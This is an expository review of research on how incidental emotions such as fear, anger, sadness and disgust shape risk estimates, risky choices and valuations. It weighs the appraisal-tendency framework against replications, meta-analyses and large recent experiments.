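The paper also reports that people's naturally occurring emotions followed the same pattern: fear was associated with higher estimates and anger with lower ones. These results are correlations, however. Someone who lived near New York could have been more frightened and also had better reason to expect another attack. Fischhoff and colleagues found that judgments of terrorism risk did depend on whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, although judgments of routine risks did not.

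### Policy and the difference between men and women

Frightened people were also more inclined to support conciliatory policies, such as better relations with the Muslim world, while angry people preferred tougher measures, such as deporting foreigners who lacked valid visas.

Perceived risk alone doesn't easily explain the anger result. If angry people think another attack is less likely, they should see less need for drastic measures to prevent one. Their support for deportation fits better with anger's tendency to make people blame and punish others, which it could do however large they think the risk is. Anger may lower people's estimate of a threat and also make them want a harsher response to it, so inferring the angry group's risk estimates from its policy preferences would give the wrong answer.

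Finally, men gave less pessimistic risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. For example, if women's estimates were on average 10 percentage points higher than men's, but only 3 points higher when comparing men and women who were equally frightened and angry, emotion would explain 70% of the gap.

If men and women could be made to feel the same, the gap might not shrink by 70%, because people's judgments may partly cause their emotions. People who expect another attack have a good reason to be afraid. The timing of the surveys doesn't rule this out, because a woman who already expected more attacks in September would probably have been frightened then and still have given a high estimate in November.

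## Do other emotions of the same valence also affect judgment differently?

If appraisals change judgment, other unpleasant emotions besides fear and anger should also differ in their effects. Lerner and Tiedens recommend comparing two emotions that differ sharply on one appraisal, and asking people for a judgment that depends on it. Sad people, for example, tend to hold circumstances responsible for what went wrong, while angry people hold another person responsible, so sadness and anger should affect judgments of blame differently. Researchers have made such comparisons for blame, gambling, prices and how carefully people think.

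### Sadness and anger

Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards compared how sadness and anger affect blame in *Beyond simple pessimism* (1993), before the appraisal-tendency framework existed. They made participants sad or angry, for instance with emotional stories, and then gave them what seemed to be a separate study within the same hour. In the first experiment, sad participants judged misfortunes caused by circumstances to be more likely than angry participants did, while angry participants judged misfortunes caused by people to be more likely. A sad person might expect to miss a flight because of fog, and an angry person because of a careless taxi driver. In the second experiment, sad participants held the situation more responsible for an ambiguous event, while angry participants tended to blame a person.

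Each group gave higher estimates than the other for one kind of misfortune, which is hard to explain by valence. If sadness differed from anger only in feeling worse, sad participants should have rated both kinds as more likely.

The result also holds when anger is compared with fear instead of sadness. *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal* (Raghunathan and Pham, 1999) cites a 1985 finding by Gallagher and Clore that angry people judged a person more blameworthy than fearful people did. However, blaming someone is almost part of being angry. These experiments support the claim that an emotion's appraisals carry over to new situations, but they don't test the longer chain of reasoning that leads from anger to a low estimate of stroke deaths.

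DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, also compared anger and sadness, and found that people overestimate the likelihood of events that match the specific emotion they feel. Angry participants gave higher estimates than sad participants for infuriating events, but not for saddening ones, such as a best friend moving away. In a later study, the same researchers tried to persuade people to support a higher city sales tax. Sad participants were more convinced by an argument about the suffering of infants with special needs, and angry participants by one about traffic delays.

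Valence congruence doesn't predict these findings, because all the events are bad. But explaining them doesn't require appraisals either. Anger may bring other infuriating things to mind, which is the old memory explanation of mood effects applied to specific emotions instead of good and bad moods. Consistent with this, Lerner and Tiedens cite evidence that sadness made people process sad words more readily, but not angry ones. A language model could show the same pattern without anything like anger, if angry words make further angry words more probable.

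Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) report in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that the effect also reversed among participants in the 2000 studies who put more mental effort into their judgments. They suggest that these participants may have been more aware of where their emotion came from. Other research shows that people who suspect their mood is influencing them can overcorrect. Under the appraisal-tendency framework, awareness should end the carry-over, which would return an estimate to neutral but not push it past that point.

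### Sadness and anxiety

Raghunathan and Pham studied choices between a safe option and a riskier one with a bigger reward. They describe anxiety, like fear, as a sense of uncertainty and low control, and sadness as a response to losing something rewarding. An anxious person should therefore want to reduce uncertainty, and a sad person should want to replace the lost reward.

Students were asked to imagine living through a one-page story meant to induce anxiety, sadness or neither. In the anxious version, a doctor urgently calls the reader in, there are hints of cancer, and the story ends before the diagnosis. In the sad version, the reader's mother dies unexpectedly. The third story describes an ordinary day. In a pretest with 53 students, each emotional story produced the intended emotion without significantly raising the other.

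The students then chose between a 60% chance of winning $5 and a 30% chance of winning $10, both worth $3 on average. In a second experiment, they chose between a well-paid job with little security and a secure job with average pay. The third experiment used the gambles again, but half the participants chose for someone else.

| Percentage choosing the riskier option | Anxious | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
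| Gamble, first experiment | 24% | 38% | 45% |
| Job | 32% | 56% | 78% |
| Gamble for oneself, third experiment | 27% | No group | 59% |
| Gamble for someone else, third experiment | 20% | No group | 29% |

The first result is weak. With about 25 people in each emotional group, the difference between 24% and 45% is around six people, and the trend in choices was not significant (p = .11), although the trend in how attractive people found the gambles was. The job experiment gave a much clearer result (p < .001 for the trend in choices). Anxious participants also said that security had mattered more to them, and sad participants said that pay had, but people may say this to justify a choice they have already made.

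The first two experiments here had a neutral group, unlike the 2001 experiment that induced fear and anger. In both, the neutral group's average preference fell between those of the anxious and sad groups but did not differ significantly from either. The evidence that anxiety and sadness affect choices differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they shift choices in opposite directions from neutral.

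If a bad mood makes people gloomy about their chances, both groups should have preferred the safer option, but the sad group did not. Raghunathan and Pham also consider whether anxious people chose differently because anxiety is more arousing than sadness. They reject this explanation because earlier research suggested that arousal makes people take more risks, and the anxious participants took fewer.

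They do not rule out that the stories affected judgment directly, apart from the emotions they caused. The anxious story leaves its reader in suspense, and the sad one is about a loss. Someone who has just thought hard about an unknown diagnosis may pay more attention to uncertainty in the next task, whether or not she feels anxious.

The third experiment offers weak evidence against the appraisal-tendency framework. Emotion had a clear effect when participants chose for themselves but little when they chose for someone else. Raghunathan and Pham conclude that people were asking themselves which option they would feel better about. If anxiety had instead made the world look more uncertain, a 30% chance should have looked unattractive no matter who was going to play. The evidence is weak because the test of whether emotion mattered more when people chose for themselves gave a p value of .06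 for the preference ratings and .36 for the choices.

*The Moderating Role of Personal Relevance on Differential Priming*, a replication about travel, found a similar pattern. Anxious participants thought travel was riskier than sad participants did, and the difference was pronounced only when the decision was their own. This supports the contrast between the two emotions, but the study measured how risky people thought travel was, while Raghunathan and Pham told participants the odds of each gamble and measured which one they preferred.

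### Sadness and disgust

Unlike these experiments, *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) tested whether an unrelated emotion affects decisions about real money. Each of the 199 participants watched one of three film clips of about four minutes, showing the death of a boy's mentor, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on a coral reef. Those who saw the first two clips, meant to cause sadness and disgust, then wrote about how they would feel in the situation they had seen.

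In a second study, presented as a different researcher's, half the participants owned a set of highlighters and could sell it. The others had only seen the set and could choose either the set or cash. Everyone made 28 choices between the highlighters and amounts from $0.50 to $14.00. The researchers picked one choice at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The amount at which participants switched to the cash shows how much they valued the highlighters. The researchers call this amount a selling price for owners and a "choice price" for the others.

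People usually want more money for something they own than others would give up to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The neutral group showed this effect, with an average selling price of $4.80 and an average choice price of $3.70.

Lerner and colleagues expected disgust to lower both selling prices and choice prices. They describe its central appraisal as being too close to something indigestible, which makes people want to get rid of what they have and avoid taking in anything new. They link sadness to loss and helplessness, which should make people want to change their circumstances. Owners can do that by selling and non-owners by acquiring something, so sadness should lower selling prices and raise choice prices.

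The results fitted all these predictions. Disgust lowered prices and removed the endowment effect. Sadness reversed it, so sad people valued the highlighters more if they did not own them. (Västfjäll and colleagues describe the result the wrong way round, with sadness strengthening the endowment effect and disgust reversing it.)

As Lerner and colleagues point out, most of these results would also make sense if bad moods made things seem less valuable. The exception is that sadness raised the choice price, though the difference from the neutral group was only just significant (p = .05). Choice prices differed much more clearly between sad and disgusted people (p < .01), while their selling prices were about the same.

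Raghunathan and Pham's idea that sad people want to replace a lost reward would explain why they give up more cash to get the highlighters, but not why they sell so cheaply, since someone who feels a loss has a reason to keep what she owns. A desire to change one's circumstances explains both, but it is a much broader motive, because many decisions could count as a change. That desire also has little to do with the certainty and control that explain the predictions for fear and anger. If researchers can choose a new appraisal for each pair of emotions, they have to choose it before they see the results.

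Later work concentrated on the choice price. *Misery is not Miserly*, a 2008 paper by Cryder, Lerner and colleagues, puts the original increase at 30%. Its abstract also reports that sadness made people give up more money only if they were highly focused on themselves.

Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the comparison between sadness and a neutral state with 111 students, different film clips and a water bottle. The average choice price for the bottle was $6.42 in the sad group and $5.35 in the neutral group. These averages were 0.40 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.49 in the original study. When Garg and colleagues pooled the two studies, they estimated a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. This is encouraging, but the interval is wide, and Lerner was an author of both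 studies. The new study also left out disgust and selling prices.

Garg and colleagues gave half the students buttered popcorn and a drink during the film. They expected the snack to reduce the effect of sadness by making up for some of the sense of loss, but it did not. Sadness raised the price by $1.56 among students who had the snack and by $0.61 among those who did not, although this difference could easily be due to chance. The original experiment had no snack, so its closest comparison is with the students who had none, and they showed the smaller effect.

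Because the popcorn didn't help, Garg and colleagues suggest that helplessness rather than loss may make sad people pay more. Garg and Lerner had earlier found that giving sad people an active choice made them feel less helpless and eat less comfort food. If helplessness is the cause, sadness may affect prices through something close to the control appraisal after all.

Findings about disgust call for some caution. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2021) repeated three published studies with 1,239 participants and three ways of inducing disgust, and found no effect on unethical behaviour in any of them. These results don't bear directly on prices, but the original price experiment had only about 33 people in each condition, and small studies can easily produce effects that disappear in larger ones.

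### Certainty and careful thinking

When psychologists studied how bad moods affect thinking, they usually induced sadness and treated it as representative of bad moods in general. Sad people appeared to examine information closely, while happy people appeared to rely on stereotypes and rules of thumb, so psychologists once thought that valence determined how carefully people think.

In the first experiment of *Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer, 1994), angry participants made more stereotyped judgments than sad participants, who did not differ from people in a neutral mood. Lerner and Tiedens report that anger also made people pay less attention to the quality of an argument and more to superficial cues. In this respect angry people resembled happy people.

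Anger and sadness differ in more than certainty, so this comparison cannot show that certainty is responsible. Tiedens and Linton tested certainty more directly in 2001, in the same set of studies that found angry people relied more on an expert source than worried people did. Polyportis and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which people relied more on stereotypes and on the source of a message when they felt disgust, contentment or anger, which involve certainty, than when they felt fear, worry or surprise, which involve uncertainty. Valence does not explain why contentment and disgust had similar effects, because only contentment is pleasant. Participants' feelings of certainty during the stereotyping task also helped explain their reliance on stereotypes.

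Sadness is harder to classify because, according to Polyportis and colleagues, it can involve more or less certainty. A widower knows what he has lost, while a woman whose husband has moved out may not know whether the marriage is over. Studies of sadness have produced conflicting results on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn from experience which decks of cards pay best. In two experiments, fearful and sad participants made worse choices than happy, angry or disgusted ones, and in one of them the sad participants did so until the end. In another study, sad and happy participants differed only in one part of the task. The researchers who ran the two experiments suggested that the results conflicted because their sad participants had felt more uncertain. That could be true, but if researchers decide how certain sadness was only after seeing the results, the theory can fit almost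 any outcome.

Polyportis and colleagues ran four experiments on how much people expect to enjoy or dislike future experiences. People feeling emotions that involve uncertainty, such as fear and hope, expected good experiences to be better and bad ones to be worse than did people feeling emotions that involve certainty, such as anger and happiness. General gloom could explain why frightened people expect to hate bad experiences, but not why they expect to enjoy good ones more than angry people do. The experiments also extend the evidence to two pleasant emotions, hope and happiness.

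### The predictions side by side

The table lists each prediction and whether valence alone could also lead to it. Here, valence alone means that any unpleasant emotion makes people more pessimistic, more cautious about risk and more careful in their thinking, and makes them value things less. A further test counts as independent if none of the original authors took part. The independent tests in the table all differed from the original studies in their procedures or slightly in what they measured, so none is an exact replication.

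| Emotion | Judgment | Predicted direction | Could valence alone predict it? | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness and anger | What causes misfortunes | Sadness: circumstances; anger: people | No | Independent, for anger and blame |
| Sadness and anger | How likely bad events are | Higher for events that match the emotion | No | Same team, on persuasion |
| Anxiety | Safe or risky option | Safer | Yes | Independent, on perceived travel risk |
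| Sadness | Safe or risky option | Riskier, with a bigger reward | No | Independent, on perceived travel risk |
| Sadness | Selling price | Lower | Yes | Same team |
| Sadness | Choice price | Higher | No | Overlapping team, with a similar result |
| Disgust | Selling and choice prices | Lower | Yes | Same team, for selling prices |
| Anger | How carefully people think | Less carefully | No | Independent, with worry as the comparison |
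| Fear and hope, compared with anger and happiness | How good or bad future experiences will feel | More extreme | No | Same team, four experiments |

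## Has the difference between fear and anger held up in replications and larger studies?

By March 2022, other researchers had cited *Fear, anger, and risk* almost 5,000 times, but Sirui Lu, Emir Efendić and Gilad Feldman found no published direct replication of its studies. Their own replication, *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, appeared online in December 2025. It is a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data, so the researchers could not change their hypotheses to fit the results and the journal could not reject the paper because the results were disappointing.

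### The registered replication

Lu and colleagues surveyed 780 American online workers with an average age of 43. Their questionnaire combined the three original studies that measured trait emotions, which had 75, 601 and 118 participants. Their results cover only lasting traits because they did not repeat Study 4, the experiment that induced fear and anger. They thought that should be done later, in a well-controlled laboratory.

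Participants rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them, compared with other online workers of the same age and gender. Twelve were bad, such as developing cancer, and eleven were good, such as doubling one's income. Participants also answered both versions of the disease problem. The researchers raised the number of lives at stake from 600 to 600,000 because they suspected that 600 deaths would no longer sound like a pandemic after COVID-19.

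The table shows how many points each answer changed for every extra point on an emotion scale, with the other two emotions held constant. Positive numbers mean more optimism, or a stronger preference for the gamble. The figures come from the manuscript that went through peer review in 2024, and the published abstract gives the same sample size and pattern of results.

| Judgment | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
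|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all 23 events | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Optimism about good events | −0.19 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| Preference for the gamble | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The first row matches the 2001 result. Fearful people were less optimistic, while angry people, like happy people, were more optimistic. The other rows are less consistent. Of the seven main hypotheses, five held up and two did not. Chambers (2024), who oversaw the peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

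### Why anger changes sign

People in the sample with higher trait anger were slightly less optimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.15. Anger was associated with greater optimism only after the analysis controlled for fear.

Three correlations are enough to see how this happens. Anger's correlation with optimism was −0.15, fear's was −0.39, and the correlation between anger and fear was 0.54. Anger's standardised weight with fear held constant is then

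(−0.15 + 0.54 × 0.39) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.061 / 0.708 ≈ +0.09

The numerator starts with anger's correlation and removes the pessimism that angry people would show because they also tend to be fearful. The denominator rescales the result because part of the variation in anger overlaps with fear. The same calculation gives fear a weight of about −0.44.

Suppose all we know about a woman is that her trait anger is one standard deviation above average. We should expect her fear to be 0.54 standard deviations above average. That extra fear goes with 0.24 standard deviations less optimism (0.54 × 0.44), and her anger goes with 0.09 more optimism. So we should expect her optimism to be 0.15 standard deviations below average, which is the correlation we started with.

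So if we know only that the tenant is hot-tempered, we should guess that he is slightly more pessimistic about his future than most people. But if we compare him with a calmer man who is just as fearful, we should guess that the tenant is slightly more optimistic. The appraisal-tendency framework concerns the second comparison.

However, that comparison depends on a rather unusual group, people who are angrier than expected from their level of fear. They may also be unusually confident, for example, which could explain both their anger and their optimism.

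A weight of 0.09 is small, though in a sample this size it is a little over two standard errors above zero. Expressed as a correlation, it is about 0.08, below the 0.12 that Lu and colleagues had named in advance as the smallest effect they were interested in. Their published analysis also held happiness constant, which raises anger's standardised weight to about 0.14. Angry people tended to be less happy and more fearful, and both of these went with pessimism, so anger looks more optimistic when the analysis holds them constant.

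In Lerner and Keltner's 2000 sample, even the simple correlation pointed slightly towards lower risk estimates, but was too weak to be significant. In the replication, which had eight times as many people, the simple correlation pointed towards higher risk estimates and was significant.

### Good events and bad events

Whether an event was good or bad hardly changed how fear related to people's judgments of their chances, but it mattered a great deal for anger. At the same levels of fear and happiness, angrier people thought both good and bad things were more likely to happen to them than to others.

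The overall optimism score averages the ratings of 11 good events and 12 bad ones, with the bad ones reversed. Averaging anger's weights in the same proportions gives (11 × 0.68 − 12 × 0.20) / 23 = 0.22, as in the table's first row. Anger's link to optimism therefore came entirely from the good events. If the questionnaire had listed only misfortunes, as the 2000 questionnaire about causes of death did, the replication would have linked anger to pessimism.

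In the replication, fear and anger both went with pessimism about bad events, and happiness went with optimism, as valence congruence predicts. This is a problem for the framework's best-known prediction, because a risk is normally the chance of something bad. Lerner and Keltner had reported in 2001 that the difference between fear and anger held for good and bad events separately as well as together.

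Valence congruence can't explain the results for good events, though, since it predicts that angry people should also think a good job offer is unlikely. Angry people's estimates of their own risks may be accurate. If they lead riskier lives, as earlier research suggested, they may have a higher chance of being sued or hurt in a car accident. The results would also fit Lerner and Tiedens's suggestion that angry people expect trouble and expect to overcome it. Or it could be that people who give high ratings on an anger scale also give high ratings on other questions.

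Lu and colleagues count the result for ambiguous events as a success for the framework, because anger had a weight of 0.51 for the events that the original paper had classed as ambiguous and only 0.10, which was not significant, for the others. The framework also predicted that anger would go with pessimism about unambiguous events, but this was one of the two hypotheses that failed. The mix of good and bad events may explain some of the gap between the two weights, since four of the seven ambiguous events were good, compared with seven of the sixteen unambiguous ones. If anger's link with an event depended only on whether the event was good or bad, this difference in the mix would produce weights of about 0.30 and 0.19, which is less than a third of the gap.

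Lu and colleagues also re-sorted the events using their own participants' ratings of how certain and controllable each one was, and several events changed category. Having a heart attack, for example, moved from ambiguous to clearly uncertain and uncontrollable. Six of the seven ambiguous events were now good, and eleven of the sixteen unambiguous ones were bad. That mix alone would produce weights of about 0.55 and 0.08, and the actual weights were 0.63 and 0.04. Most of the apparent effect of ambiguity in this version of the test could therefore be a difference between good and bad events. To separate the two, researchers would need equal numbers of good and bad events at each level of ambiguity.

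### The disease problem and hope

Angrier people leaned towards the gamble in both versions of the disease problem, as in the 2001 study. Fear had no detectable link with the choice.

Lu and colleagues suggest treating this part with caution because the pandemic may have changed how people responded to the problem. They point to the absence of the usual framing effect, in which people choose differently when the problem describes deaths instead of lives saved. But their averages do show a framing effect. On a six-point scale where higher numbers favour the gamble, participants averaged 2.80 in the lives-saved version and 3.61 in the deaths version. With 780 people answering both versions, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

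The mistake appears to be in the test. The manuscript reports the intercept of a regression, which is the predicted framing effect for someone who scores zero on fear, anger and happiness. All of those scales start at one, so nobody can score zero, and the estimate is very imprecise. If the framing effect was present, the problem worked as usual, and the pandemic is a less convincing explanation for the failure to find an effect of fear.

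The prediction for hope seems to have clearly failed. Hope should have resembled fear for ambiguous events, but more hopeful people were more optimistic about these events too. Hope also correlated more strongly with overall optimism (0.48) than any other emotion in the study did.

But the questionnaire measured hope as a belief that one can plan for one's goals and reach them. That is close to a feeling of control, which the framework links with optimism. A patient's hope for good test results, which she can't influence, is much closer to the hope that Smith and Ellsworth described, and she might score low on this scale. The failed prediction therefore counts less against the framework than it first seems, although it shows how much the framework's predictions depend on how an emotion is defined in the questionnaire.

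### Pooling the studies of fear

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and measures how much those results vary. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 136 results from 68 samples, with a total of 9,544 participants. It included experiments that induced fear, studies of trait fear and anxiety, and comparisons with people who had anxiety disorders. Some studies measured risk estimates and others measured choices.

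More fearful people tended to estimate risks as higher and make safer choices, with a small to moderate average correlation of 0.22. The average was about the same in experiments that induced fear (0.15) as in studies of trait fear in the general population (0.16), but it was higher in studies of people with anxiety disorders (0.33).

The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Cochran's Q, the usual measure of this variation, was 1,210.8, but would have been about 135 if all the studies had been measuring the same underlying effect. Individual correlations ran from −0.52 to 0.84, and in four cases fear went with significantly more risk-taking. Wake and colleagues found that the effect was no larger in studies that had created a bigger difference in fear.

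Wake and colleagues found little sign that journals had published only successful results. When researchers try different analyses until one works, their p values tend to bunch just under .05, but in these studies very small p values were the most common. They also calculate that it would take 10,264 unpublished null results to make the average effect nonsignificant. That number is less reassuring than it sounds, because it concerns only whether the effect is zero. Around 60 unpublished results averaging zero would lower a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15.

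Most experiments in this meta-analysis compared frightened people with a neutral group, but some compared them with an angry group. If fear and anger have opposite effects, frightened people should differ more from the angry group than from the neutral group. Wake and colleagues mention this comparison only briefly.

Fear's average effect was smaller against angry groups (0.13) than against neutral ones (0.25). It should have been larger if anger and fear lie on opposite sides of neutral. We would expect the smaller effect if anger moved people slightly in the same direction as fear, as in the toy model with a small appraisal weight. The difference was not significant (p = .20), only 15 of the results involved anger, and the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, these results don't support the idea that the two emotions lie on opposite sides of neutral.

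### Pooling the studies of choices

Two later meta-analyses covered several emotions but only choices. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about which emotion matters.

*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) combined 28 experiments that induced emotions unrelated to the choice. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, anger made people more willing to take risky or uncertain options, but there was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions had an effect. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (Marini, 2023) coded 114 results from 26 articles and found that fear made people slightly more cautious, while anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average.

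These findings are easier to reconcile if the question is only whether fear and anger differ. In one meta-analysis, anger increased risk-taking and fear had no significant effect. In the other, fear made people more cautious and anger had no significant effect. In both, angry people appeared more willing to take risks than frightened people. This is only suggestive, because a significant effect for one emotion and a non-significant effect for the other don't establish that the two effects differ. It is also quite unclear which of the two emotions changes the choices people would otherwise have made.

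The answer may depend on a handful of studies. An early version of the second meta-analysis, in Marini's doctoral thesis, included 46 results from 16 studies. Only four of those results were for anger. They averaged 2.26 standard deviations towards more risk, and the largest was over 6. The seven results for fear ranged from 2.65 standard deviations towards caution to 6.68 towards risk. On average they leaned towards risk, the opposite of the published conclusion.

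A shift in gambling of 6 standard deviations is implausibly large, given that the difference in average height between men and women is only about 2. Such figures more likely come from converting different kinds of statistics to a common scale, and with only four or seven results, one odd conversion can determine the average. The thesis found no significant difference between the emotions (p = .36). It also found no sign of publication bias (p = .49), but that test can't detect much when the studies are so few and their results vary so widely.

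Marini's thesis also describes experiments that suggest why the results vary. Yip and Côté found that anxiety made people more cautious unless they correctly identified its source, which fits the framework's condition that awareness should end the carry-over. Lee and Andrade found that frightened people took fewer financial risks, but that this reversed when the task encouraged them to interpret their fear as excitement. Conte and colleagues induced happiness, sadness, fear and anger, and found that both the pleasant and the unpleasant emotions made people less cautious than a neutral group, which neither valence congruence nor the appraisal-tendency framework predicts.

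### Men and women

Some of the disagreement might come from combining results for men and women. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking*, Ferrer and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments on incidental anger and pooled the data. They argued that everyday risks differ from gambles with stated odds because people learn the odds from experience and one decision often leads to the next. A single cigarette does little harm, for example, but makes the next one more likely.

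Two other experiments found effects that appeared only in men. According to Marini's thesis, Fessler and colleagues reported in 2004 that anger made men take more risks, while an unpleasant state closer to disgust made women take fewer. Masters and colleagues found in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (2025) that emotions carried over to unrelated decisions only among men.

If only men are susceptible, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would show about half the effect that men show, and a sample of women would show none. This could explain some failures to find an effect of anger. It does not fit the early trait studies very well, because more than 70% of the participants in both the 2000 study and Study 1 of the 2001 paper were women, and both studies reported the predicted link with anger. However, a general tendency to get angry may work differently from anger caused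 by a film clip. Sex differences are also easy to find by chance, because nearly every study records sex and researchers can always split the sample by it afterwards.

### Larger experiments

The largest experiment in this literature is *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), with 7,000 online participants. The researchers published a detailed analysis plan in advance. They used pairs of film clips to induce one of five states: calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust. A control group saw no clips. Participants then made risky choices with real money at stake.

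A separate group rated the clips and confirmed that they strongly affected the intended emotions. But risk-taking did not differ between any emotional condition and the control group, or between the pleasant and unpleasant conditions.

This null result is informative because the study was large. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about a thousand people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be about 0.09 standard deviations. Wake and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.15 for induced fear, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations and should have been easy to detect in a study of this size.

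It is odd that a study with real money found no effect, because Wake and colleagues had found that fear's effect was larger with real rewards (0.30) than without them (0.16). Part of the explanation may be that the two largest correlations among the studies with real rewards, 0.80 and 0.84, come from a single article about people with anxiety disorders, which are lasting conditions and very different from the fear caused by watching a film clip at home.

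The experiment provides much less evidence about anger, because the only condition that included anger also included sadness and disgust, which might have hidden any effect of anger. The experiment also measured only choices, so it doesn't show whether the frightened participants thought a car accident or a stroke was more likely.

Masters and colleagues did find that emotion carried over into how people valued risky options. This happened both with the simple material that laboratories usually use to evoke emotion and with more natural material that produced a complex emotional response. The effects were stronger with the natural material and when people faced ambiguity, meaning that they did not know the odds. But when the researchers related each person's reported emotions to their valuations, the results cast doubt on some of the links that earlier studies had claimed between particular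 emotions and risk-taking. An emotional experience can evidently change decisions even when the specific emotion that the theory names is not the cause.

Smaller experiments have had mixed results. *Fear and Anger have Opposite Effects on Risk Seeking in the Gain Frame* used emotional pictures during a gambling task and reported opposite effects only when the task presented the options as gains. In *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, the threat of an electric shock did not clearly reduce risk-taking. The researchers mention that a painful shock at the end of one trial might make some people angry during the next, which would make it harder to separate the effects of fear and anger.

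### Estimates and choices

Putting the main results side by side shows how the picture depends on what researchers measured.

| Source | Emotions | Judgment | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Traits | Estimates about one's own life | More pessimistic | More optimistic overall, but more pessimistic about bad events |
| Lu and colleagues | Traits | Disease problem | No link found | Riskier |
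| Wake and colleagues | Traits and induced | Estimates and choices together | Higher estimates, safer choices | Only as a comparison group |
| Bartholomeyczik and colleagues | Induced | Choices | No effect found | Riskier |
| Marini | Induced | Financial choices | Slightly safer | No effect found |
| *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* | Induced | Choices for real money | No effect found | Not tested separately |

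Fear's link with risk estimates seems more reliable than its link with choices. Lu and colleagues tested both in the same people and found only the link with estimates. Wake and colleagues found almost identical average effects for the two kinds of judgment, but the results varied much less for estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.27 for choices. A researcher who measures fear and asks for risk estimates can therefore expect a result fairly close to the average, but the result is much harder to predict if the study uses gambles.

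Choices are plausibly harder to shift when people know the odds, though the evidence is mixed. A frightened woman can easily overestimate her chance of a stroke because she doesn't know the true figure, but she knows that her chance of winning a $100 coin toss is one half. Fear can then change her choice only by changing how much she minds uncertainty or loss. Masters and colleagues found stronger carry-over when people did not know the odds, but in Wake and colleagues' data, fear's effect was about the same whether the odds were known (0.19) or unknown (0.18).

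Unlike for fear, the evidence for anger is, if anything, stronger for choices than for estimates. Anger was linked with riskier choices in the replication and in one of the two meta-analyses of choices, but the replication did not find its link with lower estimates of bad outcomes.

The causal claim about risk estimates therefore has little new support. The closest retest is the third study in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, which induced fear or anger and also varied whether participants took a distanced view of their feelings. The angry and frightened groups did not differ reliably in their risk estimates or risk preferences. An exploratory analysis suggested that taking a distanced view made people more optimistic by making them less afraid, which again points to fear as the emotion that matters for estimates.

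In the same paper's first study, trait fear was associated with less risk-taking and trait anger with more among people who rarely distance themselves from their feelings. Both links reversed among people who often do. If that is right, a sample could produce the original result, no result or the opposite, depending on its mix of the two groups. However, the third study induced emotions and did not find this interaction with distancing.

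One null result from a complicated experiment does not overturn the earlier findings. But the large studies since 2020 have measured traits, choices, or anger mixed with other emotions. The main evidence that making people angry rather than frightened lowers their risk estimates is still Study 4 of the 2001 paper and the national experiment after September 11.

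## Do certainty and control explain the difference?

Anger could lower risk estimates without making anyone feel more certain or more in control. The appraisal-tendency framework's explanation is right only if the tenant's anger at his landlord makes unrelated situations look more predictable and controllable, and that change lowers his estimate of stroke deaths. The mediation analysis in Study 4 of *Fear, anger, and risk* supported a role for control but not for certainty, and the study measured control without manipulating it.

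Researchers can get better evidence by changing the appraisal themselves. If a frightened woman gives higher estimates because she is uncertain, then a sad woman who doesn't know why her friend has stopped calling should give higher estimates than one who knows why. They can also look for judgments that certainty and control should not affect, or should shift in the opposite direction. Even then, a result favours the framework only if other explanations predict a different one.

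### Taking control away

Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior*, manipulated control directly. Students earned money by predicting where a dot would next appear on a circle. In the last four of eight rounds, the computer randomly displaced the experimental group's clicks, by up to 3.5 degrees at first and up to 90 degrees by the end. In a pilot with 44 students, this group then blamed outside influences and rated its control at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.11 in the control group.

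The main experiments, with 84 German and 125 Chinese students, measured anger instead of control. Students then chose how many sectors of a circle to open. Each safe sector paid a little, but one or two hidden "devil's" sectors wiped out the winnings for that round. The students who had lost control were much angrier and opened slightly more sectors, 44% against 40% in Germany and 38% against 35% in China. Neither difference in sectors opened was significant, even on one-tailed tests (p = .053 and .116). But a mediation analysis found that losing control slightly increased risk-taking through anger in both countries.

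This result doesn't fit the framework well, because having just lost control should have made the students more cautious. Beisswingert and colleagues suggest that anger restored a sense of certainty and control. They may be right, but they did not ask the angry students how much control they felt, and they did not measure certainty. The students whose clicks went astray had probably also earned less, so they may have gambled to win the money back.

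In an earlier experiment that Beisswingert and colleagues cite, people who lost control because the task was too difficult then took fewer risks. Perhaps whom or what people blame matters more than how much control they have. That would fit Ellsworth and Smith's evidence, which was stronger for agency than for certainty, but the two results come from separate experiments with different tasks.

### Changing certainty within one emotion

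Polyportis and colleagues varied certainty while keeping the emotion the same. They asked 60 postgraduates to recall a sad event. Half recalled one in which they could understand what was happening and predict what would come next, and half recalled one in which they could do neither. The students then predicted, on a scale from −6 to 6, how much they would like a chocolate bar in a week's time. The uncertain group averaged 4.21 and the certain group 3.22 (p = .023).

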